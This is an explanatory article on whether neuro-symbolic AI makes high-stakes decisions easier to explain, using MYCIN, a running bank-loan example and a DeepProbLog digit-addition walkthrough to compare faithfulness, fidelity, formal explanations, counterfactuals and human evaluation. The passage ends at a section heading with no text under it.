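# Neuro-symbolic AI and explainability: whether symbolic parts make high-stakes decisions easier to understand

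## Neural networks, symbolic programs and systems that combine them

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic programs, which apply rules that people can write down and read. In a neuro-symbolic, or hybrid, system, both parts contribute to the output. Researchers have built such systems since at least the 1990s, and interest has grown quickly since about 2020, when large language models began to show how much neural networks can do and how hard it is to trace their mistakes. Part of the appeal is that symbolic rules might make decisions easier to explain. A bank, hospital or court that uses a machine to help decide about a person may have to tell that person why, and a rule seems like a reason it could give. How well the rules explain a decision depends on what each part of the system does.

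### What a neural network computes

A neural network computes its output through many steps of simple arithmetic. Suppose a bank receives a loan application with a scanned payslip. The scan is stored as a grid of, say, 700,000 dots, each with a number for its brightness. A unit in the network's first layer multiplies each of these numbers, x₁ to xₙ, by a weight, w₁ to wₙ. It adds up the products and a constant b, then applies a simple function f, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). Many units in the layer do this side by side, and each later layer does the same to the results of the layer before it. The last unit produces a number between 0 and 1, which the bank reads as the chance that the applicant will fail to repay.

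A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights. They start at random values. The program runs the network on past applications whose outcome the bank knows, measures how far each output was from the actual outcome, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times.

A neural network's trained weights together determine everything it does, and anyone with the file can inspect them, but they cannot be read as reasons for its decisions. On a traditional credit scorecard, income earns a set number of points, and those points are meaningful because income is. The weight on a single pixel of a scanned payslip has no such meaning, because that pixel may be part of a comma on one payslip and a logo on the next. Deeper in the network, a weight's effect depends on which other units are active, and a single unit need not represent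 a single concept. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, explains that language models must represent far more concepts than a layer has dimensions, so the concepts are packed into overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. This makes the weights hard to interpret, but it is also part of what makes the network capable, because a layer with d dimensions has room for exponentially many directions that are nearly at right angles, whereas it could hold only d concepts if each had its own dimension.

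### Symbolic programs, and how MYCIN explained itself

A symbolic program works on statements. It holds facts, such as "the applicant's monthly income is 2,500 euros" and "the monthly repayment would be 800 euros", and if-then rules, such as "if the repayment is more than 30% of income, refuse the loan". An inference engine finds the rules whose conditions match the facts and adds their conclusions to the facts, which may trigger further rules. The engine can also work backwards, starting with a question, then finding the rules that would answer it and the facts those rules require. Either way, it can list the rules it applied, or "fired", and that list records the computation itself.

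In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers built expert systems by writing down specialists' knowledge as rules. One of the best known was MYCIN, a Stanford program with about 450 rules that advised physicians on bacterial infections and antibiotics. According to the project's own history, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, its explanations began with a debugging command called RULE, which Shortliffe, one of its builders, added to display the rule under consideration in the programming language LISP. The team then saw that showing the rule in English would give a physician some justification for the question on the screen. Davis, a colleague, renamed the command WHY and made it repeatable, so that a user could trace the chain of reasoning upward step by step, and added HOW for going back down. In a later survey of 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for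 a computer consultant.

In one session, MYCIN prompted the physician to enter whether the patient was a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. The physician typed WHY three times. The first reply was a rule that linked this item to immunosuppression, and the second was a rule that linked immunosuppression to treatment with corticosteroids. The third was rule 543, under which steroid treatment in a patient with bacterial meningitis counts as evidence for *E. coli* and two other kinds of bacteria. The replies showed the physician how the program would use the answer, but not why steroid treatment should point to those bacteria.

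William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, ran into this gap when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. His *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, a chapter edited from a 1983 article, gives the example of the rule "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The rule is correct, and a trace that includes it is accurate, but the program didn't contain the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A physician has to know about the damage to the teeth to weigh it against a dangerous infection. In the steroids case, the missing reason is that the drugs weaken the body's control over bacteria that normally live in it.

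The order of MYCIN's questions was also unexplained. The program tried its rules in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them, so the reason one question came before another was often just a rule number. Clancey found that physicians frequently could not say why the rules they followed were right, because the intermediate steps stay the same from patient to patient and nobody needs to think them through. A causal explanation also has no natural stopping point. Explaining the tetracycline rule soon leads to chemical bonding, and how far to go depends on what the listener already knows and wants the explanation for. Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) also no longer believed that each rule has one objective justification. He now thought it better to document what had gone wrong when earlier versions of the rule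 were used.

### One loan application, three systems

The same gap exists in lending. Suppose an applicant whose payslip shows 2,500 euros a month wants a loan with monthly repayments of 800 euros. Under the 30% rule, the bank will accept repayments of at most 750 euros. Three systems could handle the application, and in this example all three refuse it.

With a *typed-in rule*, a clerk enters the income and the program applies the rule. If the program refuses the loan, the bank can print the reason: "The repayment of 800 euros is more than 750 euros, which is 30% of an income of 2,500." The applicant can check every number and work out that an income of about 2,667 euros, or a smaller loan, would have satisfied the rule.

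The *hybrid* has a neural network that reads the income off the scan and passes it to the same written rule. The bank can print the same sentence, but now the 2,500 is the network's reading. Suppose the payslip shows 2,800, which would allow repayments of 840, and the network misread the 8 as a 5. The printed sentence would still correctly describe how the rule reached its result, and the applicant could spot the wrong income and object. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) describes the same kind of mistake in a test with pictures of simple objects. The system wrongly gave an object's material as "rubber", and the intermediate symbols showed that the network had misidentified a green cylinder. The symbols don't show why the network misread the object or the payslip, or whether it will misread the next one.

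An *end-to-end network* computes a risk score directly from the scan and the application form. The bank can report that the score was 0.81 and the cut-off 0.60. It can also run a separate method to estimate which parts of the input mattered, but someone has to check whether that estimate matches what the network computed. The network's advantage over the rule, which looks at a single ratio, is that it can use anything that predicted repayment in the past. This may include factors that the bank should not base a decision on.

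None of the three can explain why the figure is 30%. The reason may be the bank's data on defaults, a regulation or how much risk the directors will accept. As with the blackened teeth, the program doesn't contain the reason unless somebody adds it.

### Ways of combining the two parts

The payslip reader is only one way to build a hybrid. The computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted the combinations into six types, the broadest of which includes ordinary language models because their inputs and outputs are words. That type is too broad for questions about explanation, since nothing between the input and the output has to be readable. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, complain that authors often misapply the label to methods with no structured symbolic part. They reserve it for networks joined to components such as logical rules and solvers (programs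 that search for values satisfying a set of constraints). The most important question for the refused applicant is whether the system still uses the rules when it makes the decision, and the main designs differ a good deal on this.

In the type of hybrid that Kautz writes as "Neural | Symbolic", a perception layer turns raw input into concepts, which are named symbols such as "income", and a reasoning layer derives the output from them. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (Sinha, Premsri and colleagues, 2026) compares several toolkits for building such systems. In two of them, DeepProbLog and Scallop, the network supplies probabilities for the facts and a logic program works out what follows. For example, a network reading a payslip might give an income of 2,500 a probability of 0.9 and an income of 2,800 a probability of 0.1. If the rules refuse the application only at the lower income, refusal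 has a probability of 0.9. Developers can also train the network through the rules, using only the final answers. In a standard exercise, the network is trained on pairs of handwritten digits and their sums, without labels for the individual digits. This saves labelling work, but the symbols may come to mean something other than their names.

Other developers use rules only in training. They add a penalty whenever the network's output breaks a rule, for example when a higher income, with all else equal, raises an applicant's risk score. After training, the network decides without the rules, so a bank can explain a refusal no better than with the end-to-end network. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that such penalties allow trade-offs and don't guarantee that the network will follow the rules on future inputs,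 whereas a symbolic part that stays in place leaves its reasoning open to inspection. DomiKnowS, the third toolkit that Sinha and colleagues examine in depth, supports both designs, since it can apply its constraints during training and also enforce them on the final predictions.

The rules may also be learned. NeSyFOLD, one of the systems that Delvecchio and colleagues review, records which internal filters of an image classifier are active on each picture, learns if-then rules from those on-off values, and then names the filters. Rules like these are the reasons for a decision if they replace the network in making it, but they are a weaker explanation if the network still decides and the rules only summarise its behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that extracted rules often approximate the boundary between a network's possible answers without describing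 the computation that produces it. A bank that used such a rule to explain a refusal could be giving the applicant a reason that played no part in the decision.

In the newest arrangement, a language model calls a solver. Logic-LM, an early example, has the model translate a question from ordinary language into formal statements, which a symbolic reasoner then works through. In the loan example, the model would read the bank's policy document as well as the payslip and write out both the rule and the facts. People can check the steps after that, but the translation is neural, so the system can now get the rule wrong as well as the income.

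### The claim that hybrids are more interpretable

Yang, a proponent of hybrids, argues that the representations in a symbolic system are "human-understandable by construction" and that their benefit goes beyond explaining a decision afterward. In Yang's example, a system that handles refund requests exposes the refund amount as a checkpoint, so the company can inspect and change it before paying. An employee using the payslip hybrid can likewise correct 2,500 to 2,800 and run the rule again, but the end-to-end network has no such point for intervention.

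Zhang and Sheng (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, reviewed 191 studies from 2013 onwards and found the gains in explainability "less evident than imagined". They put 74 of the studies in the lowest of five classes, 110 in the next and seven in the other three. Their standard is strict. One system in the lowest class uses a network to extract colours and shapes from pictures and explicit rules to derive the answer from them. It ranks there because the step from picture to concept happens inside the network's weights. The payslip hybrid would presumably rank there too, alongside systems with no readable rules, even though it gives the applicant a sentence to check and they do not. The reviewers also based the classes on their own reading of each design and did not test whether people understood the systems.

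Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* that combining the two can make decisions harder to understand, because they are "obscured by the interactions" between the components as well as by the network's own opacity. In their Pac-Man example, a network labels the 25 cells of a grid and a program computes the shortest path that avoids the ghosts, so any one label may or may not have affected the answer. They also find that this division of labour helps with explanation, because a formal method can first identify a minimal set of cells whose labels are enough to determine the answer, and then explain how the network read only those cells.

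Marra and colleagues write that hybrids can typically count as "interpretable by design" when the symbolic reasoning is limited in complexity and the symbols mean the same thing in the neural and symbolic parts. The first condition excludes more than it seems to, because solvers can handle problems with millions of variables and nobody can follow that much reasoning, even if each rule is simple. The second can fail without any sign in the results. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) notes that hybrids may have concepts with the wrong meanings even when they perform almost perfectly. When both conditions hold, the reasoning trace accurately records the symbolic computation, but it still does not explain how the network arrived at its symbols.

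## What "explainable" can mean and how each meaning is tested

Whether the payslip hybrid is explainable depends on what the word means. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers often called their models interpretable without defining the term, and argued that it covers several distinct ideas. Some are about the model, such as whether a person can work through it. Others are about whether the explanation is true of the model, whether it answers the question somebody asked, and whether that person can use it to challenge the decision. A system can do well on one of these and badly on another, so a claim that it is explainable means little without a stated definition and test.

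### Following the model itself

A model meets Lipton's strictest definition, *simulatability*, if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters to the output in a reasonable time. The bank's 30% rule passes easily, but Lipton argues that a very long rule list or a deep decision tree (a flowchart of questions that ends in an output) can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Whether a model passes also depends on how much of it a person has to follow. In a tree with thousands of branches, a clerk may need to follow only ten questions to check one applicant's refusal, even if the whole tree is too large to understand.

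*Decomposability* requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. The points on a credit scorecard have such a meaning, unlike the weight on a pixel. Lipton warns that these meanings can be fragile even in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity.

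*Algorithmic transparency* is about training. For a linear model, one can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on a new dataset. No such proof exists for deep networks. The guarantee is useful to a bank that retrains its model every month, but it doesn't help a refused applicant understand the decision.

The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three as nested, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This does not follow from Lipton's definitions. A person can compute a short formula with inputs called A, B and C without knowing what they mean, so the formula is simulatable but not decomposable. A hybrid whose concepts have the wrong meanings has a similar problem, because a person can follow its rules correctly while "income" stands for something else.

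The obvious way to test simulatability is to give people inputs and ask them for the output, but *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that no set protocol exists. Earlier researchers had measured how far people's estimates were from a linear model's output. The 2020 survey instead counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions about formulas. To test decomposability, it asked how a formula would behave as one of its variables moved within a given range. Other researchers show people an explanation rather than the whole model. From here on, *simulatability* means how well a person can predict the output from the input and the explanation, which for a small model may be the model itself.

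### Faithful and merely convincing explanations

An explanation is *faithful* if it describes the computation that produced the output, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge would be relying on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

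Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot test faithfulness by judging explanations, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one. They also argue that checking whether explanations improve people's decisions does not test faithfulness. In their example, a tool is supposed to highlight the words that mattered to a model, but it highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's computation.

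Researchers therefore test faithfulness on the model. In an *erasure* test, they remove the inputs that an explanation ranks as most important and measure how much the output changes. They can also do the reverse and keep only those inputs. If S is the set of inputs that the explanation names, the two measures are:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without S)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(S alone)

A faithful explanation should make the first large and the second close to zero. Suppose an explanation names income as the main reason for the end-to-end network's risk score of 0.81. If the score is still 0.80 with income blanked out, the explanation is probably wrong, but not certainly, because the network may have reacted to the blank, which it never saw in training.

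Other tests scramble the model's weights to see whether the explanation changes, or retrain the model without the supposedly important inputs. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that these tests measure different things, so a method can pass some and fail others. The problem is still open, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis from November, notes that conclusions about faithfulness can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg had expected this because an explanation simplifies the model, and the information it loses will make it wrong for some inputs. They proposed asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, instead of looking for one that is always faithful.

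A hybrid's reasoning trace avoids much of this trouble, but only for the reasoning layer, and Jacovi and Goldberg would still want someone to check that the trace is faithful. They cite attention weights, which set how much each word contributes at a given step inside a language network. Some researchers treated these weights as built-in explanations until later tests cast doubt on their faithfulness.

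### How a stand-in can score 95% and explain nothing

Some explanations are themselves simple models, such as a short rule list that imitates a network. Researchers often measure the *fidelity* of such a stand-in, which is the share of inputs on which the stand-in g gives the same output as the model f:

fidelity(g) = (number of inputs xᵢ for which g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)) / (total number of inputs)

A stand-in's fidelity can be very misleading when one output is rare. Suppose a bank's model refuses 50 of 1,000 applicants. The stand-in "approve everyone" matches the model on the other 950, so its fidelity is 95%. But it doesn't match the model on any of the 50 refusals, and the refused applicants are the ones most likely to want an explanation. The bank can reveal this problem by reporting fidelity separately for each group, which would be 100% for approved applicants and 0% for refused ones.

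Although low fidelity is good evidence against a stand-in, high fidelity is only weak evidence for it, because a stand-in can match every output of the model and still give the wrong reasons. Suppose the model refuses everyone with an income below 2,000 euros, and the 50 people this affects happen to be the only applicants from one district. The stand-in "refuse anyone from that district" has a fidelity of 100% on these data but gives every refused applicant a false reason. Jacovi and Goldberg note that fidelity tests faithfulness only if we assume that two models with the same outputs also reason in the same way.

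### Reasons that guarantee the output

Formal explanations replace imitation with proof. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, describes two kinds. An *abductive explanation* answers the question "why?" with a minimal set of features whose values alone guarantee the output. A set S of features is enough to guarantee the output for an applicant x if:

for every possible input x′, if x′ has the same values as x on S, then f(x′) = f(x)

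The set is an abductive explanation if it also has no smaller part that guarantees the output. To find one, a program can start with all the features and try removing them one at a time. A solver checks whether the remaining values still guarantee the output, and if they do, the feature stays out. Every feature left in the result is needed, but a shorter explanation may exist. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) distinguishes this result from the smallest possible explanation, which requires a different search.

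A *contrastive explanation*, in this formal sense, answers "why not?" with a minimal set of features that could reverse the output if they were free to change. Suppose the bank has the 30% rule and a second rule that refuses anyone with an unpaid court debt. An applicant with an income of 2,500 euros, repayments of 800 and an unpaid court debt breaks both. There are two abductive explanations, {income, repayment} and {court debt}, because either is enough for a refusal. There are also two contrastive explanations, {income, court debt} and {repayment, court debt}, because the applicant has to fix both problems. Each contrastive explanation contains at least one feature from every abductive one, and vice versa. If the bank mentions only the income and the repayment, it gives a true and sufficient reason, but an applicant who comes back with a higher income and the same court debt will be refused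 again.

Readable models do not always give minimal reasons. Marques-Silva discusses a decision tree for tic-tac-toe boards that tests five squares to reach its output for a certain board. Two of those squares, both containing an X, guarantee that output whatever the other three contain. The path through the tree faithfully records the computation, but a reader could easily conclude that all five squares mattered.

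The guarantee must cover every possible input, so checking it takes a lot of computation for some types of model. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* describes how researchers check it for boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. They translate the model, the input and the output into logical formulas and give them to a solver. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, also describe a version that takes less computation because it checks only a sample of inputs, but its guarantee applies only to that sample.

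Importance scores measure how much each feature influences a model's output, which is different from whether it guarantees that output. SHAP, the best-known tool for producing them, scores each feature by how much learning its value shifts the model's expected output, averaged over the orders in which the features could become known. Létoffé and colleagues test the theory behind SHAP on a model with two features that can each be 0 or 1. If the first feature is 1, the output is 1. Otherwise, the output is 1.5 if the second feature is 1 and −0.5 if it is 0. When both features are 1, the first alone guarantees the output, but its score is 0 and the second feature's score is 0.25. The first feature scores 0 because learning its value raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1 if it is learned first and lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if it is learned second, and the two effects cancel out. Létoffé and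 colleagues call such scores misleading. A loan officer who took a score of 0 to mean that the feature did not matter would be wrong, even if the score was only meant to measure average influence.

### The nearest input with a different output

A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have had to differ for the output to change. The usual version looks for the nearest such input:

x* = the input x′ with the smallest distance d(x, x′) for which f(x′) ≠ f(x)

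A developer can easily test whether a counterfactual is true by running the model on x*. Whether it is the nearest depends on how the developer measures distance. Suppose the applicant with an income of 2,500 euros and repayments of 800 had no court debt. Lowering the repayments to 750 would satisfy the 30% rule, and so would raising the income to about 2,667. If d adds up the changes in euros, the counterfactual with lower repayments is nearer, at 50 euros against about 167. If d counts how many features change, the two are equally near.

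Neither distance accounts for what the applicant can do. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that a counterfactual can be perfectly faithful and still useless, for example if it requires the applicant to be a different age. Developers have to rule out such changes themselves.

### What people ask for, and what they can challenge

Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things. One of its main findings was that everyday explanations are *contrastive*. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, even if they do not name the alternative. In an example from *Explainable AI* (2017), Mr Jones opened a window "because he was hot". This does not help someone who wonders why he did not turn on the air conditioning instead, because being hot would explain either choice.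 Miller also found that people expect one or two selected causes rather than a complete list and find causes more satisfying than probabilities, and that a good explanation depends on what the listener already believes.

A counterfactual explanation may contrast the decision with an alternative the person didn't have in mind. According to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), existing techniques commonly compare the output with the closest alternative that would change the model's decision, but they should compare it with what the person was thinking. When a model can only approve or refuse a loan, there is only one alternative outcome, so the two comparisons are harder to tell apart. Even then, an applicant may want to know why the bank refused the loan instead of offering a smaller one, or why it approved a colleague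 on the same salary. To test a contrastive explanation, researchers would first ask people what they had expected, then check whether the explanation names a difference between that case and the actual one.

*Contestability* is whether the person affected can use the explanation to challenge the decision. Writing about proposed European rules, Lipton suggested that the explanation must contain claims that could turn out to be false, and that there must be a way to dispute those claims and change the decision if they are. "Your income is 2,500 euros" meets the first condition because the applicant can check it against a payslip, whereas the applicant has nothing to check "your risk score is 0.81" against. The second condition depends on the bank's procedures as much as on the model. Lipton found that little of the published work addressed contestability. One possible test would be to plant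 an error in an application, then see whether the applicant can find it from the explanation and whether correcting it changes the decision.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, took interpretability to mean that people can be given an account of a system in words they understand. They sorted the ways of testing it into three levels:

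- *Application-grounded* evaluation uses a real task and the experts who do it. A bank could measure how many wrong refusals its loan officers catch with and without the explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that explanations written by other people are an important baseline. This is the most direct evidence, but experts' time is expensive.
- *Human-grounded* evaluation uses a simplified task that ordinary people can do. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say what would have to change to get a different one.
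- *Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people and relies on a proxy, such as the number of rules. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, limits the depth of decision trees to keep them simulatable. A proxy like this is only as good as the earlier experiments that linked it to human understanding.

The best level of evaluation depends on the purpose. Erasure tests and fidelity scores involve no people, which is an advantage when testing faithfulness, if Jacovi and Goldberg are right. But these results are not evidence that people understand the system.

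This mistake is hard to rule out in most of the literature, because few researchers test their explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 used terms that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128, or 0.7% of the total, included one. The search for those terms covered only titles and abstracts, so it must have missed some studies, but even if the true number were ten times higher, the share would be only 7%.

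Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer set questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model agreed with their own answers in 88% of a small sample. User studies appeared in 11% of the papers, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness. An earlier review of 300 papers, cited by Suh and colleagues, found user evaluations in one in five. The figures differ because the reviews searched differently, and Moshkovitz and colleagues left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where studies with people are more common. In both reviews, at least four-fifths of the papers had no user evaluation.

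Research on symbolic methods also seems to include few tests with people. In *Symbols and Neurons*, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) reviewed 273 studies that used symbols to explain or constrain deep networks and found few such tests. They warn that symbolic form alone does not make an explanation understandable, because its length, layout and choice of names also matter. In *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, a review of neuro-symbolic work from 2021 and 2022, Michel--Delétie and Sarker note that researchers generally judge for themselves whether their systems are interpretable.

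The studies that do involve people are often weak. Suh and colleagues found some that only asked participants whether they thought a system was explainable, and others that compared the new method with an obviously worse one. Thirteen of the 128 did not report how many people took part. In medicine, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found an average of 34.5 users per study. Most of the researchers wrote their own questionnaires and almost none reused earlier questions, so the results are hard to compare.

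### One system, several verdicts

Suppose again that the payslip hybrid misreads an income of 2,800 euros as 2,500 and refuses the loan. A clerk who sees the figure of 2,500 and the 30% rule can predict the refusal, so the explanation passes the simulatability test. It also faithfully describes the reasoning layer, but it leaves out how the network read the scan. The counterfactual "an income of 2,667 would have been enough" is true of the rule, but it will confuse an applicant who already earns more than that. This mismatch gives the applicant grounds to contest the decision, provided the bank is willing to recheck the payslip. A hybrid with 10,000 rules could have an equally faithful trace that no applicant could follow.

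Which test result matters most depends on who needs the explanation. A developer who wants to know why the network confuses 8 with 5 needs a faithful account of the perception layer and may have days to study it. An auditor looking for discrimination needs to know how the system treats applicants in general. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this global interpretability, as opposed to local interpretability, which concerns the reasons for one decision. A loan officer may have only a few minutes to decide whether to rely on an output. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that faithfulness may not be necessary for that purpose, and the imaginary tool that highlights punctuation when the model is wrong would help the officer but mislead the developer. The applicant needs claims they can check and changes they can make.

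In practice, developers' needs seem to come first. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. About 59% wanted to understand patterns in data, the same share wanted to increase trust, and 53% wanted to debug a model. Only 9% mentioned compliance with regulations, and 44% found it difficult to explain the results to end users. The sample is small, but it suggests that many of these tools were not designed for applicants.

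### "Interpretable" and "explainable"

Researchers also disagree about whether "interpretable" and "explainable" should mean different things. Moshkovitz and colleagues call a model interpretable if its decision logic is explicit and small enough for a person to follow, and use "explainability" for methods that probe a model after training. Cynthia Rudin, one of these researchers, has long argued for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, as *NEWRON* (2021) summarises it, instead treats interpretability as a passive feature of a model and explainability as an active one that includes anything done to clarify how the model works.

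Others, including Jacovi and Goldberg and Michel--Délétie and Sarker, use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. Michel--Délétie and Sarker report that some researchers consider explainability the stronger concept, but they find the boundary too vague to apply. Miller uses both words for how well a person could understand a decision, and "explanation" for the act of explaining it to someone.

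The distinction is useful because a bank that calls its system explainable could mean that a written rule made the decision or that a separate method guessed at the reasons afterwards. But it works better for parts of a system than for the whole, because the payslip hybrid has both a readable rule and an unreadable network. From here on, *interpretable by design* describes a model, or a part of one, whose own computation a person can follow. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of the output that a separate method produces after training. "Explainable" remains the loose general term, and claims about a particular system are stated in terms of a specific property, such as faithfulness or contestability.

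## How a logical reasoning layer traces an answer to its symbols

DeepProbLog, a toolkit that connects a neural network to a logic program, illustrates what the readable part of a hybrid can explain. In its best-known exercise, which is small enough to work through by hand, the system receives two pictures of handwritten digits and must output their sum. A network identifies the digits, and a human-written rule adds them.

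### Adding two handwritten digits

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, need only two lines of code for the whole program. One line declares a network that takes an image and gives each of the digits 0 to 9 a probability. The other is the rule, which looks like this with longer variable names:

`addition(Image1, Image2, Sum) :- digit(Image1, A), digit(Image2, B), Sum is A + B.`

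The sign ":-" means "if" and the commas mean "and". The two images therefore add up to Sum if the first shows a digit A, the second shows a digit B, and A + B equals Sum.

Suppose the network reads the first image as a 3 with probability 0.8 or an 8 with probability 0.2, and the second as a 4 with probability 0.9 or a 9 with probability 0.1. There are four combinations:

| First digit | Second digit | Sum | Probability |
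|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| 8 | 4 | 12 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
| 8 | 9 | 17 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |

The sums 7 and 17 each have one *derivation*, or way of reaching the answer from the symbols, with probabilities of 0.72 and 0.02. The sum 12 has two derivations, whose probabilities add up to 0.26. The system answers 7, the most probable sum.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the two readings are independent, and they may not be if both digits come from the same smudged scan. Marra and colleagues point out that a DeepProbLog program can represent a shared cause like this, but a programmer has to add it.

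DeepProbLog calculates these numbers with a more general method than the table. To find the probability that the sum is 12, it works backwards from the rule and keeps only the seven pairs of digits that add up to 12. It runs the network on the images, fills in the probabilities and writes the remaining possibilities as one logical formula. It then compiles the formula into an arithmetic circuit, replacing every "and" with multiplication and every "or" with addition.

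The compiling step prevents double counting. In an example from Manhaeve and colleagues, an alarm goes off if there is a burglary (probability 0.1) or an earthquake (0.2), and Mary calls if the alarm goes off and she hears it (0.5). Adding the probabilities of the two derivations of her call gives 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, but this counts the case with both a burglary and an earthquake twice. The correct probability is 0.14. The digits don't have this problem, because one image cannot show both a 3 and an 8.

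### What the trace explains

The trace for the answer 7 is that the first digit is a 3, the second is a 4, and 3 + 4 = 7. Anyone who has the two images can check each part. The probabilities also show that most of the doubt is about the first image. If a person confirms that it is a 3, the probability of 7 rises from 0.72 to 0.9, and 17 is no longer possible. Marra and colleagues note that developers can also use such corrections to train the network further.

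The trace for 12 is harder to use because its two derivations cannot both be right. If the system showed only the more likely one, 8 + 4, it would leave out almost a third of the probability.

This could matter a great deal to a loan applicant. Suppose the network in the payslip hybrid gives an income of 2,800 euros a probability of 0.4, 2,500 a probability of 0.35 and 2,300 a probability of 0.25. Under the 30% rule, repayments of 800 euros are acceptable only at the highest income, so the probability of refusal is 0.6. If the bank follows the more likely outcome, it will refuse the loan even though the most likely income passes the rule. To explain the refusal faithfully, the bank would have to say that the income is probably either 2,500 or 2,300 euros, without saying which. Miller's survey suggests that people would find this explanation unsatisfying, since they prefer causes to probabilities.

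### How the training signal reaches the network

Because the training examples give only the sum, the error appears only after the rule has done its work. Suppose the label for the pair above is 12. Writing p for the first image's probabilities and q for the second's:

P(12) = p₃ × q₉ + p₈ × q₄ = 0.26

The goal of training is to raise this number, which means lowering the loss, −log P(12). The program calculates how much P(12) would change with each of the network's outputs. For the first image, the rate of change is 0.9 for p₈ (the value of q₄) and 0.1 for p₃ (the value of q₉). For the second image, it is 0.8 for q₉ and 0.2 for q₄.

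The signal therefore pushes the first image towards 8 and the second towards 9, although 8 + 9 is 17, not 12. This is because each calculation holds the other image fixed. If the second digit is probably a 4, the first should be an 8, and if the first is probably a 3, the second should be a 9. Given that the sum is 12, the derivation 8 + 4 accounts for 69% of the probability, so the push on the first image is stronger. Training moves the first image's 8 from 20% towards 69%, but the second image's 9 only from 10% towards 31%. Once 8 is the more likely reading of the first image, the signal pushes the second image back towards 4. If the digits were really 3 and 9, other training pairs would have to correct the mistake.

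The last step is to turn these pushes into changes to the network's weights. For a weight θ and the network's outputs pᵢ, the chain rule gives:

dL/dθ = dL/dP × Σᵢ (∂P/∂pᵢ × ∂pᵢ/∂θ)

The logic program supplies ∂P/∂pᵢ, and ordinary neural-network training supplies ∂pᵢ/∂θ. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced the system, describes each side as "treating the other as a black box". The two sides exchange probabilities and rates of change, but no information about which pen strokes made the network classify the digit as a 3.

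According to Marra and colleagues, this kind of training does not require a differentiable symbolic part (one whose output changes smoothly with its input), although many people think it does. EM-NeSy, a recent method, for example, calculates the probability of each symbol given the correct answer, as in the 69% above, and uses these probabilities as labels for the network. Developers can therefore keep exact rules and an ordinary solver, which also keeps the trace exact.

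The readable rule did not reduce accuracy in the digit exercise. With 30,000 training pairs, DeepProbLog got 97.2% of the sums right, compared with 93.5% for a purely neural network. With only 300 pairs, it got 67.2% right and the neural network 23.6%, though DeepProbLog's results varied widely between runs. DeepProbLog has less to learn because it needs to recognise ten digits rather than a hundred combinations. When Manhaeve and colleagues reused the trained network to add two-digit numbers, with a slightly longer program and no further training, it got 93.4% right.

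### When truth is a matter of degree

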